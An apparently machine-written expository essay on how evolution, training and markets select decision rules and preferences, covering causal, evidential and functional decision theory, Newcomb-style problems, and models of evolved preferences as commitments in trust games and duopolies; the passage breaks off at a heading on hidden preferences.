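# How Evolution, Training and Markets Select Decision Rules and Preferences

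## Decision rules, preferences and fitness

A decision rule is a procedure that takes a description of a problem and returns an act. Philosophers have proposed several and have argued for half a century about which one a rational agent would follow. Over roughly the same period, biologists and later economists worked out which behaviours and preferences spread through a population when successful agents leave more copies than unsuccessful ones. Their work is relevant to the philosophers' debate because one common way to judge a decision rule is by how well its followers do on average, and calculating that average requires weights for how often they meet each problem. One proposal is to take the weights from the process that shaped the agents, whether that was natural selection, the training of a machine or competition in a market.

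The average itself is simple. Let P(i) be the probability that an agent meets problem i, and let u(d, i) be the payoff that rule d earns there on average. The score of d is

V(d) = Σᵢ P(i) · u(d, i)

and the list of probabilities P is the problem distribution. The description of each problem fixes the payoffs. Nothing in it fixes P, and the ranking of the rules can turn on P completely. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give a deliberately silly case: a rule that always picks the act that comes earliest in the alphabet. Its followers do badly in most problems, yet they do best of all where a reliable predictor pays exactly the agents who follow it. With enough weight on that one problem, the alphabetical rule comes out on top.

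The philosopher Preston Greene gives the fullest defence of judging rules by their results in *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018). On this view, a decision theorist tests theories much as a pharmacologist tests drugs. The theorist writes down everything the agent believes about its situation, constructs an idealised version in which those beliefs are accurate, and works out the average payoff to agents who follow each theory. The best theory is the one with the highest average. Greene counts only tests in which the agent has accurate beliefs and unlimited time to think, and in which the payoffs can be specified without referring to the theory the agent follows. If a demon kills everyone who uses a certain theory, their deaths are not evidence against the theory, just as a trial in which someone poisoned the patients who took a flu drug is not evidence against the drug.

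These conditions exclude the rigged problems but don't assign weights to the rest. Greene's verdicts are relative to whichever test problems the theorist is studying, and Greene suspects that no theory is optimal in all of them. If that is right, which theory is best on average depends on the weights, and whoever chooses the weights can choose the winner. P therefore needs a source that is independent of the dispute over which theory is best.

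### Three rules in one game

The Prisoner's Dilemma is enough to show how the main theories differ. Two agents, out of contact with each other, each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, uses these payoffs, with the row agent's payoff first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 7, 7 | 1, 10 |
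| **Defect** | 10, 1 | 4, 4 |

Suppose the opponent is a near-copy of the agent. It reasons in almost the same way from the same information, so whatever the agent chooses, the opponent chooses the same with probability 0.8. Under all the theories below, the agent should maximise expected utility, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, but the theories differ in which probabilities they use.

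Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an act by its effects. The agent imagines changing its act while holding fixed everything the act does not cause. Decision theorists write the resulting probability of an outcome as P(outcome | do(act)), in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The agent's act does not affect the opponent's choice, so CDT uses the same probability q that the opponent cooperates for both acts. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 7q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 6q, and defecting has an expected payoff of 10q + 4(1 − q) = 4 + 6q. Defecting is better by 3 for every q, so a CDT agent defects.

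Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent judges an act by what it is evidence for, using the ordinary conditional probability P(outcome | act). Cooperating is evidence that the near-copy cooperates too, so the expected utility of cooperating is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 1 = 5.8. The expected utility of defecting is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2. An EDT agent therefore cooperates, and with these payoffs would do so whenever similarity exceeds 75 per cent.

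Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT). An FDT agent treats its choice as the output of a mathematical function and considers what would follow if that function gave this output wherever anyone runs or predicts it. In symbols, it uses P(outcome | do(FDT(x) = act)), where x is the description of the problem. Because the near-copy runs nearly the same function, its act shifts with the agent's in each imagined case, and the sums are again 5.8 and 5.2. Against an opponent whose reasoning is unrelated to its own, the FDT agent holds the opponent's act fixed and defects, as a CDT agent would. When exact copies play each other, CDT agents get 4 each and FDT agents get 7 each. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge a large gap in FDT, which is that nobody has a general method for working out from observation which things in the world depend on a decision rule's output. In textbook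 examples, the author supplies that information.

EDT and FDT recommend different actions when a correlation doesn't depend on anyone's reasoning. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a deadly cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. An EDT agent that values smoking at $1,000 gives up that benefit because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. CDT and FDT agents smoke because neither the act nor the rule that produced it affects whether they have the lesion.

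### Problems with predictors

Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, is the case that divides philosophers most. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take both or only the opaque one. A predictor that has been right 99 per cent of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. A CDT agent takes both boxes because their contents are already settled, and both together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. The predictor usually foresees this, so the agent gets $11,000 on average. EDT and FDT agents take only the opaque box and get $990,000 on average.

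In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent sees the contents of both boxes before choosing, and the predictor puts $1 million in the second box only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing the million, will leave the $1,000 in the first. In this version EDT agents take both boxes, as CDT agents do, because they can already see whether the million is there and leaving the $1,000 would give them no further evidence about it. The predictor foresees this, so both kinds of agent nearly always find the second box empty. An FDT agent leaves the $1,000 even when it sees the million, because agents whose rule has them take both boxes in that situation seldom find the million there.

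Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, has the same structure in a more natural setting. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers a lift to town in return for $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce payment but detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Once in town, CDT and EDT agents would see no benefit in paying. They know this in the desert, so they cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them there. An FDT agent would pay once in town, so it can make the promise honestly and survives.

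Many causal decision theorists don't find this embarrassing. They argue that one-boxers are rich because someone offered them better options. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this reply with airline passengers. People who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but buying a more expensive ticket doesn't make anyone rich. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a compromise in which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, even though actually taking one box is still irrational.

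Greene traces the dispute to two different experiments. In the first, the act varies while the prediction stays fixed, and two-boxing earns $1,000 more. In the second, the theory that the agent follows varies, starting before the prediction, and one-boxing theories earn far more. The second experiment is the relevant one for selection, because a process that copies agents according to their winnings copies the whole agent, including whatever led a predictor to fill its box. A two-boxer may correctly observe that it made the best of an empty box, but this doesn't increase its winnings. This doesn't settle whether one-boxing is rational, but it does mean that V(d), which includes the effects of other people's responses to a rule, is the right quantity for working out which rules spread.

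Suppose agents face Newcomb's problem with probability P and the smoking lesion with probability 1 − P. EDT earns $979,000 more than CDT in the first and $1,000 less in the second, so EDT has the higher score whenever P exceeds 1 in 980. The threshold also depends on the size of the stakes. If the pleasure of smoking were worth a thousand times as much, the threshold would rise to just over a half. Scoring decision rules this way therefore requires a common unit of payoff as well as a probability distribution over problems.

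The reversals also occur without contrived correlations such as the lesion. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, builds a game in which EDT loses to a version of causal decision theory due to Dmitri Gallow. A chooser sees how a fair coin has landed and announces "Up" or "Down". A demon, who has predicted the chooser's strategy but has not seen the coin, then guesses the result. After heads, every theory recommends Up. After tails, an EDT agent announces Down, which reveals the result to the demon, and it averages 42 across the game. Gallow's agent always announces Up, so the demon learns nothing about the coin, and the agent averages 127. Much of that lead comes from a payoff of 400, which the chooser receives when the coin lands heads and the demon guesses wrong. If the 400 is replaced with any positive amount below 60, the EDT agent has the higher average, although both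 agents make the same choices as before. The demon responds only to predicted behaviour, so Greene's ban on payoffs that refer to the agent's theory does not exclude the game.

P would no longer matter if one rule did at least as well as every rival in every admissible problem. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that no theory can win in all settings, but they hope that FDT wins or ties in all "fair" ones, where the outcome depends only on what the agent does in the problem at hand. They report that they could not construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses. They also could not define fairness, and their own example shows why. In it, any agent that acts as a copy of an FDT agent does is punished. The punishment depends only on behaviour, yet the FDT agent always loses and agents with other rules may win. Until someone supplies a definition that settles whether such problems are fair,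 P is still needed.

### Fitness and stability

Evolutionary theory provides a common measure, fitness, which is the material payoff that determines how fast a type spreads, whatever its bearer wants. A type is anything that agents inherit or copy as a unit. The copying need not be biological. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) points out that the same models cover changes in beliefs and norms.

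What an individual tries to maximise can differ from its fitness. Alger (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, writes w(x, y) for the fitness of an individual who plays x against y, and u(x, y) for the individual's subjective preference, the function it tries to maximise. An individual for whom u = w is a fitness-maximiser. A spiteful one might have u(x, y) = w(x, y) − ½w(y, x), so it would give up some fitness to lower the other's. It acts on u, but the number of copies it leaves depends only on w.

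The analysis of which population states last starts with the Nash equilibrium, a profile of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. The equilibrium is strict if any player who deviates alone does worse. Mutual defection in the table above is a strict Nash equilibrium because a lone cooperator gets 1 instead of the 4 it would get by defecting. An equilibrium that is not strict may not last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a game in which each player earns 2 if both play the first strategy and 1 otherwise. A population that plays the second strategy is in equilibrium because a single deviator still earns 1. But when two deviators meet, they each earn 2, and their type spreads.

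John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced a condition in 1973 that rules this out. Write π(a | b) for the payoff of strategy a against strategy b. A strategy σ is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy μ, either

- π(σ | σ) > π(μ | σ), or
- π(σ | σ) = π(μ | σ) and π(σ | μ) > π(μ | μ).

While newcomers are rare, almost everyone's opponent is a resident, so the type that does better against residents has higher fitness. If the two types do equally well against residents, the difference in fitness depends on how they do in the rare meetings with newcomers. Every strategy that forms a strict Nash equilibrium with itself is evolutionarily stable, and every evolutionarily stable strategy forms a Nash equilibrium with itself, though not necessarily a strict one.

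An evolutionarily stable strategy can still give a poor result. In the Stag Hunt, Alger's running example, two hunters who both go for the stag earn more than 1 each, a hunter who goes for the hare earns 1 for certain, and a hunter who goes for the stag alone gets nothing. Both strategies are evolutionarily stable. A population of hare hunters stays as it is because a rare stag hunter almost never meets another, and so usually gets nothing. Some games, such as Rock-Paper-Scissors, have no evolutionarily stable strategy.

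To follow a population over time one needs a rule for how the shares change. In the simplest, a type with share p and fitness W has the share pW/W̄ in the next generation, where W̄ is the average fitness of the population. For small steps, and apart from a factor that affects only the speed, this becomes the replicator equation:

dp/dt = p(W − W̄)

A type's share grows at a rate equal to its fitness minus the average. Selection therefore favours any type that beats the current average, even if its spread lowers that average. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, if half the population cooperates, half defects, and everyone meets at random, cooperators average 4, defectors 7, and the population 5.5. Cooperators fall to 36 per cent of the population after one generation and 23 per cent after two. As they disappear, average fitness falls from 5.5 towards 4, which is what everyone earns when all defect.

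### What selection acts on

In that calculation, each individual inherited an act, either cooperating or defecting, and performed it against every opponent. Two other units of inheritance are possible, and they behave differently.

The unit of selection may be a preference. Suppose an agent values its own payoff plus a fraction *a* of the other player's. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 7 + 7*a* to the agent and defecting is worth 10 + *a*. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 1 + 10*a* and defecting is worth 4 + 4*a*. In both cases cooperation is better exactly when *a* is greater than one half, so an agent with that much concern for others cooperates in this game even if it reasons causally. Unlike a born cooperator, it adjusts when the payoffs change. If the lone defector's payoff rises from 10 to 20, an agent with *a* = 0.6 that expects the other player to cooperate will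 defect, because defecting is now worth 20.6 to it and cooperating is worth 11.2.

Selection may also act on the decision rule. An FDT agent that cares only about its own payoff cooperates with a near-copy and defects against a stranger, while the born cooperator and the concerned agent cooperate with both. If they meet only near-copies, all three earn the same payoff, so selection doesn't favor any of them over the others.

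Economic models of preference evolution, known as the indirect evolutionary approach, let preferences vary and hold the decision rule fixed. Agents in these models play a Nash equilibrium of the game as they themselves value it. Topper notes that searching for a Nash equilibrium already assumes causal reasoning, since each player holds the other's act fixed while considering its own. Decision theorists usually vary the rule and give every agent the same desire for money. Real agents inherit or learn both preferences and decision rules to some extent, so a finding that one preference spreads may hold only for agents who reason causally, and a finding that one rule spreads may hold only for agents who care only about their own gain.

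Selection also enters the score V(d) in two places. First, it filters out rules that score low for a given P, because they leave fewer copies and eventually vanish. This test covers more problems than Greene's. Greene excludes problems in which the prediction came before the agent was born, arguing that they measure the efficacy of an "agent generator" and not the agent's own rationality. Natural selection is an agent generator, so the payoffs in those problems affect which rules survive, just as other payoffs do.

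The agents that pass the filter then become part of the environment. In the calculation above, meeting a cooperator and meeting a defector were different problems, and an agent faced each with a probability equal to that type's share of the population. Each type's fitness was its score V(d), with these shares as P. The score for defecting therefore changed with the shares, from 7 when half the population cooperated to 4 when nobody did. Ronald Fisher's explanation of the sex ratio, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as the beginning of evolutionary game theory, also makes fitness depend on the shares of each type. Where females outnumber males, a male can expect more grandchildren than a female, and this advantage shrinks as males become more common, disappearing when the numbers are equal.

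The same influence extends to the decision problems that philosophers study. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that nobody would smoke in a population of EDT agents, so the correlation between smoking and the lesion, on which the smoking problem depends, could not arise. Newcomb's problem and the hitchhiker's predicament require somebody who can predict what the agent will do, and selection can spread or remove that skill. How often such problems occur therefore depends partly on which agents have already survived, which complicates any attempt to infer P from the process that shaped them. Agents whose behaviour others can predict can also benefit from their preferences in a new way, because a preference can serve as a commitment. A hitchhiker who would hate to break a promise, for example, gets the lift without any unusual decision rule.

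## How a preference can work as a commitment

The hitchhiker's dislike of breaking promises costs $1,000 on arrival, and it is worth having only because the driver can detect it before offering the lift. The economist Thomas Schelling studied such advantages in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A bargainer or an adversary can gain by giving up options if the other side knows about it. In the game of chicken, a driver who visibly tears off the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. *A commitment account of norm externalisation* defines a commitment as something that raises both the relative payoff of carrying out a later act and other people's expectation that the act will follow. Both parts are necessary, so a driver who tears off the wheel in secret gains nothing. Schelling thought that reputation makes many agreements enforceable, since people who cheat lose future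 partners. Reputation doesn't help strangers who will never meet again.

Robert Frank, also an economist, suggested that emotions can bind people in those cases. A blush may give away a lie and embarrass the liar, but Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, sees a great advantage in being known as a blusher where people need to trust each other. In Frank's model, as Koliofotis (2021) describes it in *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality*, honest and dishonest people pair up for a single Prisoner's Dilemma. They show informative but noisy signs of emotion, such as posture, perspiration and facial expression, and honest people give up some of their payoff to recognise each other. The model contains no dishonest people who look honest, and Koliofotis points out that such people would drive honesty to extinction.

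The same mechanism can support less attractive traits. A reputation for taking revenge whatever the consequences can deter robbers, even though the revenge itself gains nothing. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) argue in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* that commitment explains anger and vengefulness as well as honesty, and that this explanation doesn't require repeated interactions or any special population structure.

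In 1992 Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari turned the idea into a general method. Economists had usually taken preferences as given, but Güth and Yaari asked which preferences are evolutionarily stable (Alger and Weibull, *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, 2018). They found that a taste for reciprocity was stable in a simple game between two players who knew each other's preferences. Güth and Hartmut Kliemt named the method the indirect evolutionary approach in 1998.

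### From preferences to fitness

The approach has three steps: preferences determine behaviour, behaviour determines fitness, and fitness determines which preferences spread. The first step assumes that agents reach a Nash equilibrium before selection acts on them. Alger and Weibull give the usual justification that behaviour adapts much faster than preferences do.

An unusual preference affects its owner's fitness directly, through the owner's own behaviour, and indirectly, through how other agents treat the owner because of the preference. The direct effect is usually a loss, because an agent that doesn't aim at fitness will usually not choose the act that is best for its fitness, given what the others are doing. The indirect effect can be a gain or a loss, and the preference spreads if the indirect gain is larger than the direct loss. There is no indirect effect if others cannot see the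 preference and never learn to anticipate the behaviour it causes.

### A trust game

How well a preference works as a commitment depends heavily on what others can see, as an example with invented payoffs shows. A trustor decides whether to trust a trustee. If trusted, the trustee decides whether to repay or exploit the trust.

| | Trustor gets | Trustee gets |
|---|---|---|
| **No trust** | 1 | 1 |
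| **Trust, then repayment** | 2 | 2 |
| **Trust, then exploitation** | 0 | 3 |

Apart from the units, this is a case of the game that Berninghaus, Güth and Kliemt analyse in *From Teleology to Evolution*. They represent a conscience by a number m, which the trustee subtracts from the value of exploiting. Here exploiting is worth 3 − m to the trustee and repaying is worth 2, so a trustee repays if m is greater than 1, and how far m is above or below 1 makes no difference. The number m affects only the choice, so a trustee who exploits has a fitness of 3 however guilty it feels. We therefore need to compare only two kinds of trustee, those whose conscience makes them repay and those who exploit. The comparison is the same if agents take turns as trustor and trustee, because an agent's conscience doesn't affect what it earns as a trustor.

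Suppose first that trustors always see the trustee's type. They trust a trustee with a conscience, because trusting earns them 2 rather than 1, and refuse to trust an exploiter, because trusting would earn them 0 rather than 1. Trustees with a conscience therefore earn 2 and exploiters earn 1, so trustees with a conscience replace exploiters. The direct effect of a conscience is a loss of 1, because the trustee repays and earns 2 when it could have exploited and earned 3. The indirect effect is a gain of 2, because a conscience wins the trustor's trust, and an exploiter would earn 3 with that trust but earns only 1 without it.

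Now suppose that trustors never see types and know only the share c of trustees who have a conscience. Trusting earns a trustor 2c on average, and not trusting earns 1, so trustors trust everyone when c is greater than one half. Exploiters then earn 3 and trustees with a conscience earn 2, so c falls until it reaches one half. Below one half, trustors stop trusting, every trustee earns 1, and selection no longer favors either type. But if a few trustors still trust by mistake, exploiters earn slightly more than trustees with a conscience, and conscience slowly disappears.

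Between these extremes, the trustor sees the trustee's type with probability p, the same for both types. When it does, it trusts only a trustee with a conscience. Otherwise it relies on c, as before. If c is below one half, a trustee with a conscience gets 2 when the trustor sees its type and 1 when the trustor does not, an average of 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p. An exploiter gets 1 either way. If c is above one half, a trustee with a conscience always gets 2, while an exploiter gets 1 when the trustor sees its type and 3 when the trustor does not, an average of p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p.

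| Share with a conscience | Conscience earns | Exploiter earns |
|---|---|---|
| **Below one half** | 1 + p | 1 |
| **Above one half** | 2 | 3 − 2p |

In the first row, conscience does better for any p above zero, so it spreads even from a tiny share. In the second row, it does better only if 2 > 3 − 2p, that is, if p > 1/2. So if p is above one half, the whole population ends up with a conscience. If p is below one half, the share with a conscience settles at one half, whether it starts above or below that level.

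At that resting point, a trustor who cannot see the trustee's type is indifferent between trusting and not trusting, and trusts just often enough that both types earn the same. If the trustor trusts with probability t, trustees with a conscience earn 1 + p + (1 − p)t and exploiters earn 1 + 2(1 − p)t. These are equal when t = p/(1 − p). If p is one quarter, trustors trust a third of the trustees whose type they cannot see, and both types earn 1.5.

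The two thresholds are both one half, but they depend on different payoffs. The trustor's payoffs determine the share of conscientious trustees at which trust begins, while the trustee's payoffs determine how visible types must be for conscience to take over completely. If exploiting paid 5 instead of 3, exploiters would earn 5 − 4p in a trusting population, and p would have to exceed three quarters for conscience to take over. Below that level, the share of conscientious trustees would still settle at one half.

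Berninghaus and colleagues consider trustors who always get a signal of the trustee's type that may be wrong, instead of sometimes seeing the type clearly. Suppose the signal is right 80 per cent of the time for both types, and let c be the share of trustees with a conscience. After a favourable signal, the chance that the trustee has a conscience is 0.8c / (0.8c + 0.2(1 − c)), which exceeds one half only if c is above 20 per cent. Below that share nobody trusts, even after a favourable signal, so a rare conscience has no advantage and cannot spread. Between 20 and 80 per cent, trustors follow the signal, trustees with a conscience earn 1.8, exploiters earn 1.4, and conscience spreads. Above 80 per cent, trustors trust everyone whatever the signal, and exploiters earn more. The share with a conscience therefore settles at 80 per cent if it starts above 20.

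Trustors may also have to pay for information. In the model of Berninghaus and colleagues, trustors who pay for a signal have no reason to keep paying once every trustee has a conscience, and a few exploiters can then enter unnoticed. The result that conscience takes over completely whenever p is above one half therefore depends on information being free.

### A duopoly

In the trust game, visible commitment makes both sides better off, since each earns 2 instead of the 1 they would earn under mistrust. It has the opposite result when two firms compete. Suppose the firms sell the same good, production costs nothing, and the price is 30 minus their total output. If the other firm produces y, a profit-maximising firm produces (30 − y)/2. When both do this, each produces 10, the price is 10 and each earns 100.

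Now suppose a firm may act as if each unit cost k to produce, although the true cost is zero. A negative k is an imaginary subsidy and makes the firm produce more than a profit-maximiser would. If both firms know each other's bias, firm 1 produces (30 − 2k₁ + k₂)/3, and firm 2's output is given by the same formula with k₁ and k₂ swapped.

A firm with k = −3 that faces a profit-maximiser produces 12, and its rival cuts output from 10 to 9. The price is 9, so the biased firm earns 108 and its rival 81. Had the rival stayed at 10, the price would have been 8 and the biased firm would have earned 96. The bias therefore directly lowers the firm's profit by 4, but indirectly raises it by 12 because the rival produces less.

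Against a profit-maximiser, the best bias is −7.5, which gives an output of 15 and a profit of 112.5. A firm that could commit to its output before the other moved would choose the same output. As biased firms spread, they meet each other more often. Against a rival with bias k₂, the most profitable bias is k₁ = −(30 + k₂)/4, so the more aggressive the rival, the closer to zero the best bias is. When both biases are −6, each is the best response to the other. Each firm then produces 12 and the price is 6. Buyers gain from the lower price, but each firm earns 72 instead of the 100 it would earn if both were profit-maximisers.

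The biased population lasts only because its members can recognise a profit-maximiser and respond to it. A firm with the bias of −6 produces 14 against a profit-maximiser. The profit-maximiser then produces 8 and earns a profit of 64, less than the 72 that each biased firm earns against another. If the biased firm mistook it for another biased firm and produced 12, the profit-maximiser could produce 9 and earn 81, more than the 72.

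The general version of this example comes from Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*. They interpret the bias as overconfidence, since a firm with k = −6 behaves like one that expects the price to be 6 higher than it will be. If an agent's material payoff is (α − b·xⱼ − xᵢ)xᵢ, where xᵢ is its own action and xⱼ the other's, the population converges to an overestimate of

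b²α / (4 + 2b − b²)

which is 6 when α = 30 and b = 1. They state the formula for b between −1 and 1, and the calculation above extends it to 1. Convergence doesn't depend on the initial mix, provided that every bias in the range is present at the start. The overestimate is positive whether b is positive or negative. When b is positive, each agent's action hurts the other, and an overconfident agent makes its opponent back off. When b is negative, each agent's action helps the other, and an overconfident agent encourages its opponent to do more.

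Concern for the other player evolves differently in the same game. Heifetz and colleagues let each agent put a weight on the other's payoff and find that, for a narrower range of b, the weight converges to −b/(2 + b). This is 0.25 (moderate altruism) when b = −0.4 and about −0.17 (mild spite) when b = 0.4. Which preference spreads depends on whether the agents' actions help or hurt each other, and on which preferences are available.

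Alger gives a similar example of people fishing in a common lake. When two fitness-maximisers meet, each earns 16. A visibly spiteful newcomer, who maximises their own fitness minus half of their opponent's, fishes more, makes the opponent fish less, and earns about 16.02 against a fitness-maximiser. That is enough for spite to invade, although two spiteful people who meet earn only about 14.8 each.

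### The general result

In the mid-twentieth century, the economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman argued that competition justifies treating firms as profit-maximisers, because the market eliminates firms that behave in any other way. The duopoly is a counterexample, and *What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) shows that it is typical of a very large class of games.

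They write an agent's subjective payoff as its material payoff plus a distortion, Uᵢ = πᵢ + Bᵢ(xᵢ, xⱼ, τ), where the number τ measures the strength of the distortion and B is zero when τ is zero. A distortion could be altruism when τ is positive and spite when it is negative, or over- and underconfidence. Starting from two agents who maximise their material payoffs, a slight change in agent i's τ changes its fitness at the rate

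(∂πᵢ/∂xᵢ)(dxᵢ/dτ) + (∂πᵢ/∂xⱼ)(dxⱼ/dτ)

The first term, the direct effect, is zero because an agent that is already maximising its payoff is at the top of a smooth curve, where a tiny step to either side barely changes the payoff. The second term, the indirect effect, is zero if the opponent's action has no influence on agent i's payoff, if the opponent doesn't react, or by coincidence in some other cases. Heifetz and colleagues prove that these cases are exceptional.

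The duopoly shows the difference in scale. With k = −3, the direct loss was 4 and the indirect gain 12. With a bias one tenth as large, k = −0.3, the firm produces 10.2 and its rival 9.9. The direct loss falls to 0.04, a hundredth of what it was, while the indirect gain falls to 1.02, roughly a tenth. Even when a bias brings only a small indirect gain, the direct loss is smaller than that gain if the bias is small enough.

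So in almost every game in the class, and for almost every kind of distortion, an agent with some degree of the distortion has higher fitness than one with none when the opponent maximises material payoff. Under any process in which fitter types grow faster, the population does not converge to agents who all maximise material payoff. Fitter types may grow faster through inheritance, education or imitation, or because successful agents take part in more of the interactions. The theorem doesn't identify which preferences survive or show that kindness does better than spite, since a slight distortion that helps in one direction usually harms in the other.

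The theorem's conditions exclude many familiar games. Actions must vary continuously, payoffs must be smooth, and the agents must play a pure equilibrium at which no action is at the limit of its range. In a game with a few discrete acts, a slight distortion usually changes nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, concern for the other player has no effect until it passes one half, and in the trust game a conscience has no effect until m passes 1. A visible conscience spreads in the trust game because it causes a large change in behaviour, which the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem also doesn't apply to most infinitely repeated games, because they have so many equilibria that a slight change of preferences doesn't determine which one the agents will play next. "Almost every game" refers only to the mathematical space of smooth games, and many of the games agents play may fall outside it.

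The proof also assumes that the agents play the equilibrium that matches their actual preferences. The simplest justification is that they can see each other's preferences, but Heifetz and colleagues point out that agents can sometimes reach the same equilibrium by trial and error. Suppose the firm with k = −3 meets a profit-maximiser that doesn't know about the bias and responds only to the last output it observed. The biased firm produces 11.5 against a rival output of 10, the rival responds with 9.25, and within a few rounds their outputs are close to 12 and 9. An agent can thus commit itself through consistent behaviour even when others can't observe its preferences, provided it keeps to that behaviour long enough for them to adjust.

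An agent without the preference can also get the benefit by sending a delegate who has it. Heifetz and colleagues note that the same theorem makes hiring a delegate with different preferences beneficial in almost every game of this class. This gives owners a reason not to give their delegates exactly their own goals.

When agents observe preferences only some of the time, commitment weakens more gradually in the duopoly than in the trust game. If firms see each other's biases in a fraction p of their encounters, and otherwise know only the mix of biases in the population, the formula of Heifetz and colleagues gives an imaginary subsidy of 60p/(9 + p). This is 6 when p is 1, about 3.2 when p is one half, and about 0.7 when p is one tenth. The bias disappears only when p is zero, because a small bias reduces a firm's profit so little that even an occasional reaction from a rival makes up for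 the loss.

Heifetz and colleagues have no comparable theorem for noisy observation. Games in which players are uncertain about each other's preferences usually have many equilibria, and a bias that helps in one equilibrium can hurt in another. For the duopoly game with b strictly between −1 and 1, where the equilibrium is unique, they prove that biases survive when each firm sees the other's bias with a random error. Their proof assumes that the error has a maximum size, so that a large enough bias can never be mistaken for no bias.

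## What changes when preferences are fully, partly or never observed

The trust game and the duopoly each let one kind of preference vary, a conscience in the first and a bias about costs in the second. Such results can depend on which preferences the modeller left out, so in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007) the economists Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya let every possible preference over outcomes compete. They worked out which outcomes last at different levels of observability, p, the probability that a player sees the opponent's type before acting.

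### The model

Two agents from a very large population meet at random and play a symmetric game with a finite number of acts. The fitness of an agent who plays x against y is π(x, y). A type is a utility function that assigns a number to every pair of acts, so in a game with two acts, four numbers describe a type. Some types prefer one act whatever the other player does, and some want the other player to do well or badly. One type is indifferent between all outcomes. The proofs use it because any behaviour is optimal for it, including whatever would help it invade.

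Each player sees the other's type with probability p, independently of what the other player sees. A player who sees nothing knows only how common each type is. Both then play an equilibrium, in which every type does what is best by its own preferences, given how the others behave. Write b(θ, θ′) for what type θ does when it sees type θ′, and b(θ, ∅) for what it does when it sees nothing. When θ meets θ′, its expected fitness is

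p² π(b(θ, θ′), b(θ′, θ)) + p(1 − p) π(b(θ, θ′), b(θ′, ∅)) + p(1 − p) π(b(θ, ∅), b(θ′, θ)) + (1 − p)² π(b(θ, ∅), b(θ′, ∅))

The four terms cover the cases in which both see their opponent's preferences, only θ does, only θ′ does, and neither does. A type's overall fitness is the average of this expression over all the opponents it may meet.

A population and its equilibrium are stable if

- all the incumbent types have the same fitness, and
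- after any new type enters in a small enough share, the enlarged population still has an equilibrium close to the old play, and in every such equilibrium the incumbents earn at least as much as the entrants.

Entrants can therefore upset an outcome either by earning more than the incumbents or by making the old behaviour impossible to sustain. An outcome is stable if at least one population of preferences makes it stable. The theorems are mostly about outcomes rather than preferences, because an entrant that behaves exactly like the incumbents earns the same as they do, so selection does not remove it.

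### Visible preferences and the secret handshake

When p is 1, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other strategy gives higher fitness when both players use it. The argument, known as the secret handshake, goes back to Arthur Robson's *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990), which showed how a mutant could destroy an evolutionarily stable strategy that gives lower fitness than another one. The mutant carries a signal that doesn't lower its fitness, and it looks for the same signal in each opponent. Mutants who recognize each other this way play the better strategy together, but against anyone else they play as the rest of the population does.

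In the model of Dekel and colleagues, an agent's visible preferences serve as the handshake. Suppose that all incumbents perform b with each other and that both players would be fitter if both performed a. A few agents of the indifferent type enter, performing b with incumbents and a with one another. If their share of the population is ε, then

- incumbents earn π(b, b), and
- entrants earn (1 − ε) π(b, b) + ε π(a, a), which is more.

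The incumbents can tell that they are facing an entrant. Herold and Kuzmics (2009) explain in *Evolutionary stability of discrimination under observability* that the incumbents don't react because their preferences concern only what each player does. The entrant plays b, and b is still a best reply to b. If the population contains several types, an entrant can copy how one of them plays against every incumbent, so each incumbent type must at least play efficiently with its own kind.

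This changes the conclusion from the duopoly, where both firms ended up overproducing and each earned 72. Entrants who produce 12 against such a firm also earn 72. If they produce only 7.5 against each other, the price is 15 and each earns 112.5, so they invade. Overproduction survived in the earlier model only because no available preference combined these two behaviours.

Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma fails for the same reason. With the payoffs used earlier, entrants earn 4 in most meetings, where they defect against incumbents, and 7 in the rest, where they cooperate with each other.

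Mutual cooperation is stable at p = 1, but only with the right preferences. Suppose the incumbents prefer to cooperate with a cooperator and to defect against a defector. They will still prefer to cooperate with someone who defects only occasionally. An entrant who defects a tenth of the time can exploit this and earn 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 10 = 7.3, more than the 7 from mutual cooperation.

The type that sustains cooperation is indifferent between cooperating and defecting when its opponent is certain to cooperate, and strictly prefers to defect if there is any chance that the opponent will defect. Two such agents can cooperate with each other in equilibrium. If an entrant ever defects against them, they are certain to defect and the entrant earns at most 4. An entrant who always cooperates with them earns at most 7, and no pair of entrants can average more than 7, so entrants do no better than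 the incumbents.

### Hidden preferences

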